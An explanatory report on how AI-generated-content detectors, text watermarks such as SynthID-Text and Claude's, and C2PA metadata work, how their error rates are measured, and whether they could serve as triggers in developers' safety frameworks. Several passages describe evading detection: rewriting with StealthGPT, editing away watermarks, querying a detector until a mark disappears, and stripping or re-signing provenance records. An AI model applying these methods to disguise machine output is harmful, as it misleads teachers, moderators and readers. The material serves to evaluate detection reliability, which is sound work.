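# Reliability of AI-generated content detectors and their use as triggers in AI developers' safety frameworks

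## What are AI-content detectors, and how could a safety policy depend on them?

An AI-content detector is a system that estimates whether text, an image, a recording or a video came from a person or a machine. Teachers, publishers, social media companies and AI developers want such estimates, usually for reasons other than the quality of machine-made content. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* that people need to assess a text differently once they know its origin. A teacher who learns that a language model wrote an essay can no longer read it as evidence of what the student understood, and a moderator who learns that many similar posts are machine-made may suspect that they belong to one campaign.

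Developers could also use detectors in their safety policies. Since 2023, a number of developers have published policies that require them to hold back a model or strengthen its safeguards if certain tests give certain results. A detector's result could in principle be one of these triggers. A developer might refuse to release a model whose output no detector can recognise as AI-generated, or suspend a user whose uploads a detector repeatedly flags. Whether such rules are sensible depends on how often detectors miss AI-generated content, how often they flag human work, and whom the errors harm.

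### Origin and harm

An AI-content detector estimates whether content was generated by AI, while a *harm classifier* judges whether content breaks a policy, regardless of who or what made it. GPTZero, a commercial product for text, is a detector. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards institute NIST, lists it among the tools that examine how predictable a text is and how its words cluster. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives an example of a harm classifier, quoting documentation from the chipmaker NVIDIA about a video content safety classifier that blocks harmful visual output from the company's Cosmos system. A detector should flag an AI-generated picture of a birthday cake but not bomb-making instructions that a chemist typed by hand, while a harm classifier should flag only the instructions.

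Safety documents often mention both content filters and AI-content detectors, sometimes a few lines apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, puts content filters among the controls that operate while a model is in use, and provenance and content detection among the tools for monitoring the wider ecosystem afterwards. This division makes sense because a developer already knows where its own model's output came from and needs to determine whether it is harmful. The developer may not know the origin of content that a user uploads, that appears on a social network or that is scraped for training data.

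### Three families of detector

A *forensic detector* looks for traces of AI generation in content that nobody has marked, such as regularities in an image's pixels. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) treats this as a statistical test between the distributions of natural and AI-generated content. The generator's developer need not cooperate, so anyone can run a forensic detector on any content. But the traces are by-products of generation that grow fainter as generators get better at imitating natural content, and they can appear in human work by coincidence. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes trained classifiers of this kind as prone to false alarms and easy to evade. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offered one for text and later withdrew it.

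A *watermark* is a hidden statistical signal that a generator embeds in pixels or word choices as it produces content, and that a matching detector can test for. Because the signal is deliberate, human work should match it only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely that is. For this reason, *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that guarantees about false alarms are often possible for watermarks but difficult for forensic detectors. However, a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark, as *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide from the US think tank Brookings, points out, so a negative result doesn't rule out another company's generator. People can also remove watermarks. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed hidden watermarks, namely Google, Meta and Amazon. Google's system marks all of the company's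 AI-generated imagery, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025).

*Provenance metadata* is a signed record of how someone made and edited a file. It is attached to the file but separate from the content itself. The best-known standard comes from C2PA, an industry-led coalition whose members include Google, OpenAI and Sony. Cameras and image generators can both sign their output under this standard, so a record can support a claim of authenticity as well as a claim of machine origin. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe provenance as answering "where did this come from?" and forensic detection as answering "does it look fake?" The signature makes later tampering evident, but the record can still be misleading if the file was altered before signing. NIST gives the example of a camera that signs a picture its own built-in AI has already altered. Records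 are also easily lost because many platforms strip metadata from uploads to protect privacy, and how to attach a record to raw text remains an open research question.

A watermark or valid signature is good evidence when present, but its absence proves little. NIST says absence could become informative in some settings if marking became widespread.

Policy documents do not always distinguish between these families. Fábrega and colleagues analysed 49 documents from the United States and the European Union, most of them bills, and found that "watermarking" sometimes meant only hidden signals and sometimes meant every method of tracking content. Under a broad enough reading, a developer could comply by attaching a metadata label that disappears the first time the content is uploaded.

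### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most forensic and watermark detectors produce a score, often meant as the probability that an item is synthetic, rather than a yes or no. Someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the detector flags the item. In a hypothetical example, a developer tries a detector on 100 human-made items and 100 AI-generated ones, with the threshold at 0.5.

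| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human-made items | 5 (false positives) | 95 (true negatives) |
| 100 AI-generated items | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |

The *false positive rate* is the share of human-made items that the detector flags, here 5 per cent. The *true positive rate* is the share of AI-generated items that it flags, here 80 per cent. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.9, the false positives might fall to 1 and the true positives to 55. The same detector would then miss 25 more AI-generated items and wrongly flag four fewer human-made ones. As long as some human-made items score higher than some AI-generated ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and which kind to prefer depends on what a flag triggers.

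Watermarks make it easier to choose a threshold that limits false positives. Their detectors typically return a p-value, the probability of finding a signal at least this strong in content without the watermark. If the developer flags only items with a p-value below 0.001, about one unmarked item in a thousand will be flagged, provided the statistical assumptions hold. For a forensic detector, someone has to measure the false positive rate on samples of human work, and the result is reliable only if those samples resemble the content the detector is used on. Metadata mostly needs no threshold, since a signature is either valid or invalid.

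The table also classes every item as wholly human or wholly machine-made, but many are a mix. A photographer may, for example, use AI to remove one object from an otherwise real picture. Knott and colleagues suggest counting a text with a few scattered machine suggestions as human and one dense with them as AI-generated. This seems reasonable but leaves a wide range of texts in between unclassified. The same researchers would also let a detector give no result for very short texts, where confidence is bound to be low.

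### How a safety framework turns a measurement into an action

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that links test results to safeguards and to decisions on training, release and access. The first appeared in September 2023. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve in the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Many safety frameworks are built around what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments. The developer describes a path to severe harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help, and states how capable a model would have to be to make that possible. It tests its models against that level and commits in advance to a response if one reaches it: tighter security, limits on deployment, real-time monitoring, or a halt. A *trigger* is a condition, set in advance, that binds the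 developer to act once it is met. Frameworks also use "threshold" for the capability level, though they usually describe that level in words rather than as a cutoff on a score. A detector would add a numerical score to documents that mostly lack one. That precision is part of its appeal as a trigger, but it also calls for caution because an unreliable instrument can produce a precise score.

OpenAI gave a public example of the mechanism in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, and the highest level, Critical, requires safeguards even while a model is still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after internal tests and expert assessments it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.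 It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also added monitors to the model's agentic uses, in which the model acts through tools. These monitors trigger a security response to review and interrupt risky activity.

OpenAI acted because it had not ruled out that Astra was at the Critical level, though it had not established that it was. A developer can act on such thin evidence when a false alarm mainly wastes its own time and money, but doing so is much harder to justify when a false alarm harms someone who had no part in the decision. The Astra tests and monitors concerned capability and behaviour, not the origin of content, and none of the threat models that METR tabulates for the twelve frameworks depends on whether people can recognise a model's output. Using a detector as a trigger would therefore mean adding a different kind of measurement.

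### What a detector could trigger

A safety policy could include a *release gate*, under which the developer releases a model only if its output is detectable. Knott and colleagues proposed making this a legal duty. Any organisation building a general-purpose generator for public use would have to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting the generator's output before release, then offer that tool to the public for free. They didn't specify the method, which could be a watermark, a statistical test or a private log of everything the model has produced. The tool would search the log the way a plagiarism checker searches old essays.

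A release gate depends on the detector's error rates across a sample of human and machine content it has not seen before, rather than on any single flag. If the test is too lenient, the developer releases a model whose output people cannot reliably recognise. This harms teachers, moderators and readers, as well as anyone whose work the public tool wrongly identifies as machine-generated. If the test is too strict, the developer loses sales and customers wait for a model that was already detectable enough. Even a gate that works may drive users away. In one survey that Fábrega and colleagues cite, 30 per cent of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output. Knott and colleagues expect errors of both kinds and leave the acceptable level to those who interpret the law, because it will change as evasion improves. That keeps the statute flexible, but a developer would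 still need to set a specific threshold to use such a gate.

In *escalation*, a flag opens an investigation but doesn't decide its outcome. If a developer suspects that someone is running fake accounts with its model, detecting its own watermark across a batch of posts would give staff a reason to look further. NIST suggests that detection without provenance data may be better suited to analysts, who can work out whether a particular item is AI-generated and how to respond, than to the general public. A false positive wastes staff time and intrudes on the privacy of the person under review, possibly without their ever knowing. At the 5 per cent false-positive rate in the table, 100,000 human-made posts would produce 5,000 false alarms, and investigators who repeatedly find nothing may become less thorough. A false negative has little visible effect on the developer, but it lets the campaign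 continue to harm its targets.

In *restriction*, the flag itself blocks content or limits an account, with no investigator involved. A false positive then harms the author, who loses a post or an account and has to prove they wrote their own words. When OpenAI decided not to deploy a watermark it had developed for text, its stated concerns included even a low false positive rate and, as Fábrega and colleagues report, the stigma for non-native speakers who use language models legitimately. Even a correct flag can cause that stigma and harm someone who broke no rule, because much synthetic content is harmless. Restricting content based on a detector alone therefore makes sense only where a rule prohibits content because of its origin, such as a ban on undisclosed deepfakes. In other cases, the developer also needs a harm classifier or a person to judge whether the content is harmful.

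When a company uses a detector to restrict content, false negatives harm the audience, such as an employee whom a cloned voice persuades to make a bank transfer. False positives can also harm the public. Gazis and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", the advantage public figures gain when they exploit uncertainty about synthetic media to deny authentic evidence. If a company blocked a genuine recording as a fake, a public figure would gain this advantage without having to deny the recording.

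## How do the detectors work?

Each detector measures some property that differs between human and machine-made content, and whatever erases that property defeats it.

### Likelihood methods for text

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), drawing one according to those probabilities, and repeating. A *likelihood method* runs an existing text through a language model and records the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. These probabilities tend to be higher for generated text than for text written by people.

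*Perplexity* sums this up in one number. For a text of L tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the perplexity is about 2.5. If it gives them 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the perplexity is 10. The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

Perplexity depends on a text's subject as well as its author. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the "capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. Their example is a passage GPT-4 wrote when asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words are fairly predictable given the request, but a detector receives only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an unlikely pair. The passage's perplexity was well above the average for human text, so a detector based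 on perplexity alone would have classified it as human.

One remedy is to compare the text with slightly altered copies of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, mask random two-word spans until they have hidden 15 per cent of the words, and have a second language model fill the gaps. They make 100 such copies and compute

d = log p(original) − average log p(altered copies)

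The detector then divides d, the passage's log-probability minus the average for its copies, by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −200 and its copies average −215 with a standard deviation of 5. The result is 3, which suggests that a machine wrote the passage. A human passage at −260 might have copies that average −261 with the same standard deviation, for a result of 0.2.

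This test relies on the shape of the model's log-probability function. Generated text tends to lie near a local peak, where almost any small rewrite lowers the log-probability. Human text tends to lie on a slope, where some rewrites raise it and others lower it. Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates, up to a constant factor, the negative sum of the function's second derivatives, which is why they call the signal "curvature".

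*DetectGPT* measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random AI-generated item scores higher than a random human-made one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). On news articles, its method averaged 0.97 across five generators, compared with 0.83 for plain log-probability. However, this test used each generator's own probabilities, which outsiders often can't obtain, and all five generators are small by current standards. The method is also slow because it scores 100 altered copies of each text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids the copies by comparing the probability of each token with those of the alternatives at that position.

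Binoculars, the method that Hans and colleagues propose, deals with the capybara problem by estimating how improbable a machine's own words would have been in the same place. It uses two related models, M₁ and M₂, and computes

B = log perplexity under M₁ / log cross-perplexity of M₁ and M₂

The program calculates the *cross-perplexity* by taking one model's full list of next-token probabilities at each position and measuring how improbable those predictions are, on average, under the other model. An odd subject raises both the top and the bottom of the ratio, but human word choice raises mainly the top, so a low B suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written, while DetectGPT labelled it human. Binoculars also detected over 90 per cent of ChatGPT samples at a false positive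 rate of 0.01 per cent, without being tuned on any ChatGPT text.

B measures whether a similar language model would have been likely to produce the text, not whether one did. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the machine range, because language models have largely memorised it. Random strings of tokens scored around 1.35, further into the human range than most human writing.

Likelihood methods also depend on how closely the scoring model resembles the generator. Binoculars originally used two versions of Falcon-7B, an open model, and Hans and colleagues speculate that it could recognise other companies' output because modern language models share much of their design and training data. That resemblance may not last. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Binoculars with the original pair on text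 from 23 language model versions and found a median AUROC of 0.67. A better-matched scorer can restore much of the performance. In *kNNProxy* (2026), Binoculars averaged 0.990 after the researchers aligned one of its two models with the generator. This required samples of the generator's text, and a moderator with a post of unknown origin may not know which generator to sample.

Newer methods measure the same kind of signal in different ways. *SPADE* (2026) describes one, NTS, that scores a text at a high and a low temperature (a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even or more concentrated) and uses the difference between the two scores. All of these methods are vulnerable to edits that replace likely words with unlikely ones.

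### Trained classifiers for text

To build a classifier, the developer collects human and AI-generated texts, labels them, and adjusts a neural network until its scores separate the two groups. GPTZero now works this way. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), its network learns from large collections of human text and of output from several language models. The same paper describes Pangram, a commercial rival that pairs human samples with closely matching AI-generated ones.

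The pairing matters because a classifier can use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to who or what wrote the text. If the human examples were mostly student essays and the AI-generated ones mostly news reports, the classifier could score well by recognising news reports. Closely matched pairs leave few differences besides phrasing and structure. The classifier may then learn to detect patterns such as the "this isn't X, it's Y" construction, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives as an example of what detection software looks for.

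A classifier therefore doesn't need access to a generator's probabilities, but it works only while the patterns it learned remain common in machine text and rare in human text. Those patterns may be absent from a new generator's output or removed by an editor. In the test on 23 model versions, the median AUROC was 0.55 for a classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 0.60 for one trained on a later open model. Both classifiers are old, and a vendor that retrains regularly should do better. Even so, *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) found that both trained classifiers and likelihood methods did worse on data unlike the data they were developed on.

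### Images, video and speech

Image generators leave different traces because many of them first produce a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it in steps. A network might double the grid's size by inserting zeros between neighbouring values. This creates a second copy of the original pattern at high frequencies, which is visible in a Fourier transform, a way of rewriting an image as a sum of waves ranging from broad gradients to pixel-by-pixel alternation. The network's later layers smooth over the gaps but often leave part of that copy behind as faint, regularly spaced peaks.

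An analyst finds such peaks by subtracting a smoothed version of the image, which removes most of the visible scene, and applying a Fourier transform to what is left. A program can then compare the peaks with those of known generators. The trace consists of fine detail, so blurring weakens it, resizing moves or blends the peaks, and JPEG compression discards many of the frequencies that contain them. Real photographs can also contain regular patterns, because cameras interpolate colours between neighbouring sensor cells and JPEG processes an image in blocks of eight by eight pixels.

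Another approach reuses a network trained for a different purpose, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The developer leaves the network unchanged, runs real and AI-generated images through it, and fits a simple classifier to the lists of numbers it outputs, called features. A network trained from scratch on one generator's images tends to learn that generator's particular flaws and to treat everything else as real. The reused network's features are less specific, so the classifier may also work on images from new generators and depend less on the finest pixel detail. But if all the real training images were JPEG files and all the fakes were PNG files, the classifier could learn to recognise the file format instead.

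*Reconstruction* methods use part of the generator itself. Many image generators work on a compressed representation of a picture, which a decoder turns into pixels as the last step. To test an image x, the detector compresses it with the matching encoder E, rebuilds it with the decoder D, and measures

error = ‖x − D(E(x))‖

Some detectors encode an image, reconstruct it with an image generator's decoder, and measure how much the result differs from the original. An image that came from that decoder should barely change, whereas a photograph usually loses some detail, so a small difference suggests AI generation. A variant for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, converts the image back towards noise and then regenerates it.

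This method measures how well a particular decoder can reproduce the image. It needs access to that decoder or a similar one, and it may miss images from a generator built on a different one. Compressing a generated image or adding grain to it introduces detail that the decoder can't reproduce, which raises the error and makes the image look real to the detector. A real photograph of clear sky may look generated because it has little detail to lose. So may a real photograph that an AI editing tool has passed entirely through the decoder to change one corner.

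Video detectors can apply all these tests to single frames and combine the scores. They can also check whether skin texture flickers from frame to frame, whether a swapped face stays aligned with the head, and whether lip movements match the sounds. These cues depend on motion, so they may survive processing that removes pixel traces, but a short clip or a still face offers few of them. Video compression also smooths away small changes between frames.

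Many speech generators first predict a *spectrogram*, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and then use a vocoder to turn it into a waveform. The vocoder has to fill in information that the spectrogram lacks, such as the exact timing of the waves, and may leave unnatural timing or high-frequency residue. Some detectors analyse the spectrogram directly, while others fit a classifier to features from a network pretrained on speech. A traditional telephone line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, so it removes any traces of synthesis above that range from a cloned voice, and background noise can mask the traces that remain.

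### Watermarks in text: SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses for text from its Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text changes only how the program draws each token and leaves the language model unchanged.

First, the program combines a secret key with the four most recent tokens to produce a *seed*, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can recalculate. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, called a g-value, in each of m layers. The program then holds a tournament. With three layers, it draws eight candidates from the model's usual probabilities and arranges them in pairs. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first-layer g-value wins, and the program breaks ties at random. The four winners compete on their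 second-layer values, and the last two on their third-layer values. The program adds the overall winner to the text and computes a new seed for the next token.

Suppose the model considers only "cold" and "chilly", each with a probability of 0.5. If the first-layer values are 1 for "cold" and 0 for "chilly", "cold" wins the match unless both candidates are "chilly", so its probability rises to 0.75. After some other preceding words, the values would be reversed and its probability would fall to 0.25. Its average probability over many seeds stays at 0.5, so the watermark need not make the text worse. In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, Dathathri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text.

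The tournament leaves a detectable trace because winners have high g-values more often than chance would produce. In the example, the winner's average first-layer value is 0.625 instead of 0.5. If the model had given "cold" a probability of 0.94 and "chilly" 0.06, the average would be only about 0.53, and if only one word were possible, it would be exactly 0.5. The watermark is therefore weaker when the next word is more predictable. Each layer also reduces the randomness left in the word choice, so later layers add less evidence than earlier ones.

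To test a text, the detector calculates the seeds again from the key and the text, looks up the g-values of the tokens that actually appear, and averages them over all layers and positions. It doesn't need the language model. If the text has no watermark, each g-value should behave like a fair coin toss, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. The average of m × n independent tosses, for m layers and n tokens, then has a variance of 1/(4mn). BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the blog of the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, gives the resulting test as

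z = (mean g − 1/2) / sqrt(1/(4mn))

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 layers. With m = 30 and a mean g of 0.52, a text of 200 tokens gives z = 0.02 × sqrt(24,000), or about 3.1. About 0.1 per cent of unmarked texts would reach that z by chance. With 50 tokens, z is about 1.5, which about 6 per cent of unmarked texts would reach. The table also includes a weaker mark and a longer text. The percentages are the false positive rates a developer would have to accept to flag the text.

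| Tokens | Mean g of 0.52 | Mean g of 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | z ≈ 1.5 (6%) | z ≈ 0.8 (22%) |
| 200 | z ≈ 3.1 (0.1%) | z ≈ 1.5 (6%) |
| 800 | z ≈ 6.2 (below one in a billion) | z ≈ 3.1 (0.1%) |

Halving the strength of the watermark quadruples the amount of text the detector needs. Dathathri and colleagues describe a version of the detector that returns no verdict when the score is inconclusive, which keeps error rates low on the texts it does classify.

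These false positive rates hold only if the g-values of unmarked text are independent fair coin tosses. Repetition breaks that assumption, because the same sequence of five tokens always produces the same g-values for the fifth. If every such sequence in a 200-token text appeared twice, the text would provide only as much independent evidence as 100 tokens. A z of 3.1 would then correspond to a false positive rate of about 1.4 per cent, 14 times the stated rate. A detector can avoid this by counting each sequence only once.

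A fixed key can also bias the test. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander et al., 2025) points out that any particular key will happen to favour some common phrases, which might raise the expected average for human text from 0.5 to, say, 0.505. With a single layer, this shift adds only 0.14 to z over 200 tokens, but about 3.2 over 100,000 tokens, enough to flag a human-written book. The researchers tried 50 keys for each configuration on unmarked text and kept the one whose results were closest to chance. They then checked on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents that the predicted false positive rates matched the observed ones. The guaranteed false positive rate can therefore hold in practice, but a developer has to test its own key to know whether it does.

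Code leaves little room for a watermark. In one experiment, a language model rewrote a short program while applying a related watermark. At a low temperature, the program still worked, but the test did not detect the watermark over 414 tokens (p = 0.21). At a high temperature, the p-value fell below one in a billion, but the program no longer worked.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 to comply with an EU requirement to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method but doesn't give the settings, as BLOPIG notes. The 30 layers and the mean of 0.52 above therefore illustrate the mathematics and may not apply to Claude.

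According to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched since 2 August 2026 apply the watermark worldwide, both in Anthropic's own products and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic has since added it to many older models. For six of these, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or related sampling settings.

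Access to the detector is much narrower. It is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and for selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. In late November, Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people could not test a text. A technical reason for caution is that anyone with the key can forge the mark as well as find it. Anthropic could run the detector as a public service without revealing the key, but unlimited queries would let people revise a text until the mark disappeared.

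Neither of Anthropic's two pages gives a false positive or true positive rate. According to BLOPIG, the detector should catch long, unedited passages with "essentially zero false accusations", which is plausible given the statistics. But the same post calls for a measured false positive rate on scientific writing, where standard phrases and citation lists repeat often. It also asks whether Anthropic counts repeated sequences only once. Until someone publishes a measured rate, the low false positive rate is an expectation based on the test's design.

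Watermarks are harder to detect in text that is short, exact or edited. A short passage has too few tokens for reliable detection, and the United Nations University notes that the EU code of practice excludes texts under 200 tokens from marking. When text must be exact, as with code or the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, the model has no choice of tokens in which to hide a signal. Editing weakens the watermark, and each changed word also alters the seeds for the next few tokens. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it.

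A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved, but not that it was the author. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI signature if they use Claude to clean up or translate them. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the watermark may be too weak to detect. If Claude translates the draft, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the full watermark even though every idea came from a person. The detector can't distinguish such a translation from a text that Claude wrote entirely.

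The watermark doesn't identify the user, organisation or conversation, so Anthropic can't trace a suspicious post to an account from the watermark alone. As with other watermarks, a negative result does little to show that the model didn't write the text. For some Claude models, a changed sampling setting can also cause a negative result.

### Signed metadata

When Claude produces a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, Anthropic attaches a Content Credential under the C2PA standard, stating that Claude made or processed it. The software computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the content changes. It puts the hash into a record with details of how the file was made, signs the record with a private key, and attaches a certificate that names the signer and contains the matching public key.

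A checking tool first uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact record. It then checks that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts, because anyone can make a certificate in Anthropic's name. Finally, it computes the file's hash again and compares it with the one in the record. A mismatch means the content has changed since it was signed. None of these steps involves a secret, so Anthropic can offer its file checker free to everyone while it restricts its text detector.

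The check is exact, but it works only while the record stays attached. Converting the file to another format, saving it again in software that ignores the standard or taking a screenshot can produce a copy that looks the same but has no record. Removing the record takes no skill, and the tool then reports that it found no credential, just as it would for an ordinary photograph. Someone could also sign the stripped copy with their own valid certificate, and the tool would confirm the new signature without revealing the earlier one. As a partial remedy, C2PA allows a hidden watermark in the image to point to a stored copy of the lost record, but this works only if the watermark survives.

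## How should a detector's error rates be measured?

Vendors and researchers often sum up a detector's performance in one figure, even though its error rates change with its threshold. Two common choices are AUROC and *accuracy*, the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. A detector can score very well on both and still be useless as a trigger.

### What accuracy and AUROC hide

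Suppose a developer tests two detectors on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI-generated ones. Detector A scores 950 of the human texts below every AI text and the other 50 above every AI text. Detector B scores 900 of the AI texts above every human text, and the other 100 have the same spread of scores as the human texts.

Detectors A and B both score a random AI text above a random human one 95 per cent of the time. Detector A scores 50 of the 1,000 human texts above every AI text and the other 950 below every AI text. With Detector B, 90 per cent of AI texts outscore every human text, and the other 10 per cent outscore a random human text half the time. Suppose the developer will tolerate at most ten false positives among the 1,000 human texts. To meet that limit with Detector A, it has to set the threshold above most of the 50 high-scoring human texts, which is also above every AI text, so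 it catches no AI texts. With Detector B, it can meet the limit and still catch at least 90 per cent of them.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 97.5% | 95% |
| True positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% | 0% | 90% |

AUROC doesn't distinguish the two detectors, and accuracy is higher for the wrong one. A *ROC curve* shows the difference. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Detector A's curve runs along the bottom of the graph until the false positive rate reaches 5 per cent, then jumps to the top. Detector B's curve starts at a true positive rate of 90 per cent and climbs slowly. AUROC is the area under the whole curve, so most of it comes from thresholds that nobody would use to suspend accounts, because they would flag 20, 50 or 90 per cent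 of human work.

Accuracy also depends on the share of test items that are AI-generated. If 1 per cent are, a detector that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate.

### Fixing a false positive cap

Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes a better method, in which an institution first decides the highest rate of false accusations it will accept. An analyst then finds the threshold that keeps each detector within that limit and reports the true positive rate there. This also makes different detectors comparable, because a false positive rate of 1 per cent means the same for all of them, while a score of 0.9 may mean quite different things on different detectors.

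Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call this limit a "policy cap". The two University of Chicago researchers collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every text, on the same topic and at a similar length. They tested three commercial detectors, GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai, and the old classifier that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 output.

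The commercial products are hard to tell apart by AUROC. Across all genres and generators, the lowest value was about 0.998 for Pangram, 0.984 for Originality.ai and 0.960 for GPTZero. OpenAI's classifier ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. The differences between the commercial products are much clearer under the caps. The table gives the share of AI text that each product detected, as a rounded range over the four generators.

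| False positive cap | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98–99% | 49–93% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | over 99% | 77–99% | 0% | under 1% |
| 1% | over 99% | 86–100% | 97–100% | under 1% |
| 5% | over 99% | 99–100% | 97–100% | 2–3% |

GPTZero's results were much like Detector A's. Its false positive rate was 0.71 per cent at thresholds of both 0.1 and 0.9, so about 14 human texts must have scored near the top of the scale. A cap of 0.5 per cent allows only nine false positives in 1,992 texts. Apparently, any threshold high enough to meet that cap would have missed every AI text.

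Fourteen errors are also a weak basis for choosing between caps. A *95 per cent confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95 per cent of repeated samples. For 14 errors in 1,992 texts, the interval is about 0.4 to 1.2 per cent, so GPTZero's true rate on such texts could be below the 0.5 per cent cap or above the 1 per cent cap.

At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai flagged only 0.1 per cent of human texts but missed between 3 and 37 per cent of AI texts, depending on the generator. It ranked most AI texts above the human ones, as its high AUROC suggests, but scored many of them below 0.5. At the same threshold, OpenAI's classifier missed fewer than 2 per cent of AI texts but flagged 95 per cent of human texts.

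Jabarian and Imas also tried setting the threshold, separately for each detector and genre, to maximise *Youden's J*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The highest false positive rate in any genre was then 0.75 per cent for Pangram, 2.2 per cent for Originality.ai, 2.4 per cent for GPTZero and 78 per cent for OpenAI's classifier. But Youden's J gives equal weight to a percentage point of false positives and a percentage point of misses, which would be strange for a rule that suspends people's accounts.

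Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Jabarian and Imas could find these values because they knew which texts were AI-generated, and they measured the error rates on the same texts. They did this to give each product its best chance. But a threshold chosen this way is partly fitted to chance features of one sample, and it may produce more false positives on another. A developer should choose the threshold on one set of texts and measure the error rates on a different set.

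Performance on very short passages is harder to judge. On passages under 50 words, the highest false positive rate in any genre was 2.5 per cent for Pangram and 3.3 per cent for GPTZero. Pangram missed 22 per cent of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, which was probably two out of nine, since all the miss rates for short news are multiples of one ninth. Originality.ai returned an error for some of the short passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison. Scoring it only on the passages it could process might have made it look better than it was. A test report should therefore state how many items a detector failed to process.

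The AI samples can be unrealistic as well. One short passage by Claude Sonnet 4 in the paper's appendix is a refusal to make jokes about people with dwarfism. Nobody would post that as their own writing, so detecting it is weak evidence that a detector works in practice. In a harder test, Jabarian and Imas ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detection. Depending on genre and generator, Pangram missed up to 5 per cent of the rewritten texts, Originality.ai 2 to 21 per cent and GPTZero 26 to 77 per cent.

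The average fee for each AI text caught in the main test was 2.3 cents for Pangram, 4.2 for Originality.ai and 5.7 for GPTZero. These figures exclude the harm from false accusations, which for many triggers would far outweigh the fee.

### How much a clean result proves

At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human texts in the main test. That doesn't show that its false positive rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is p and a tester checks n independent human texts. Each text escapes a flag with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

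(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The first equation then becomes np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

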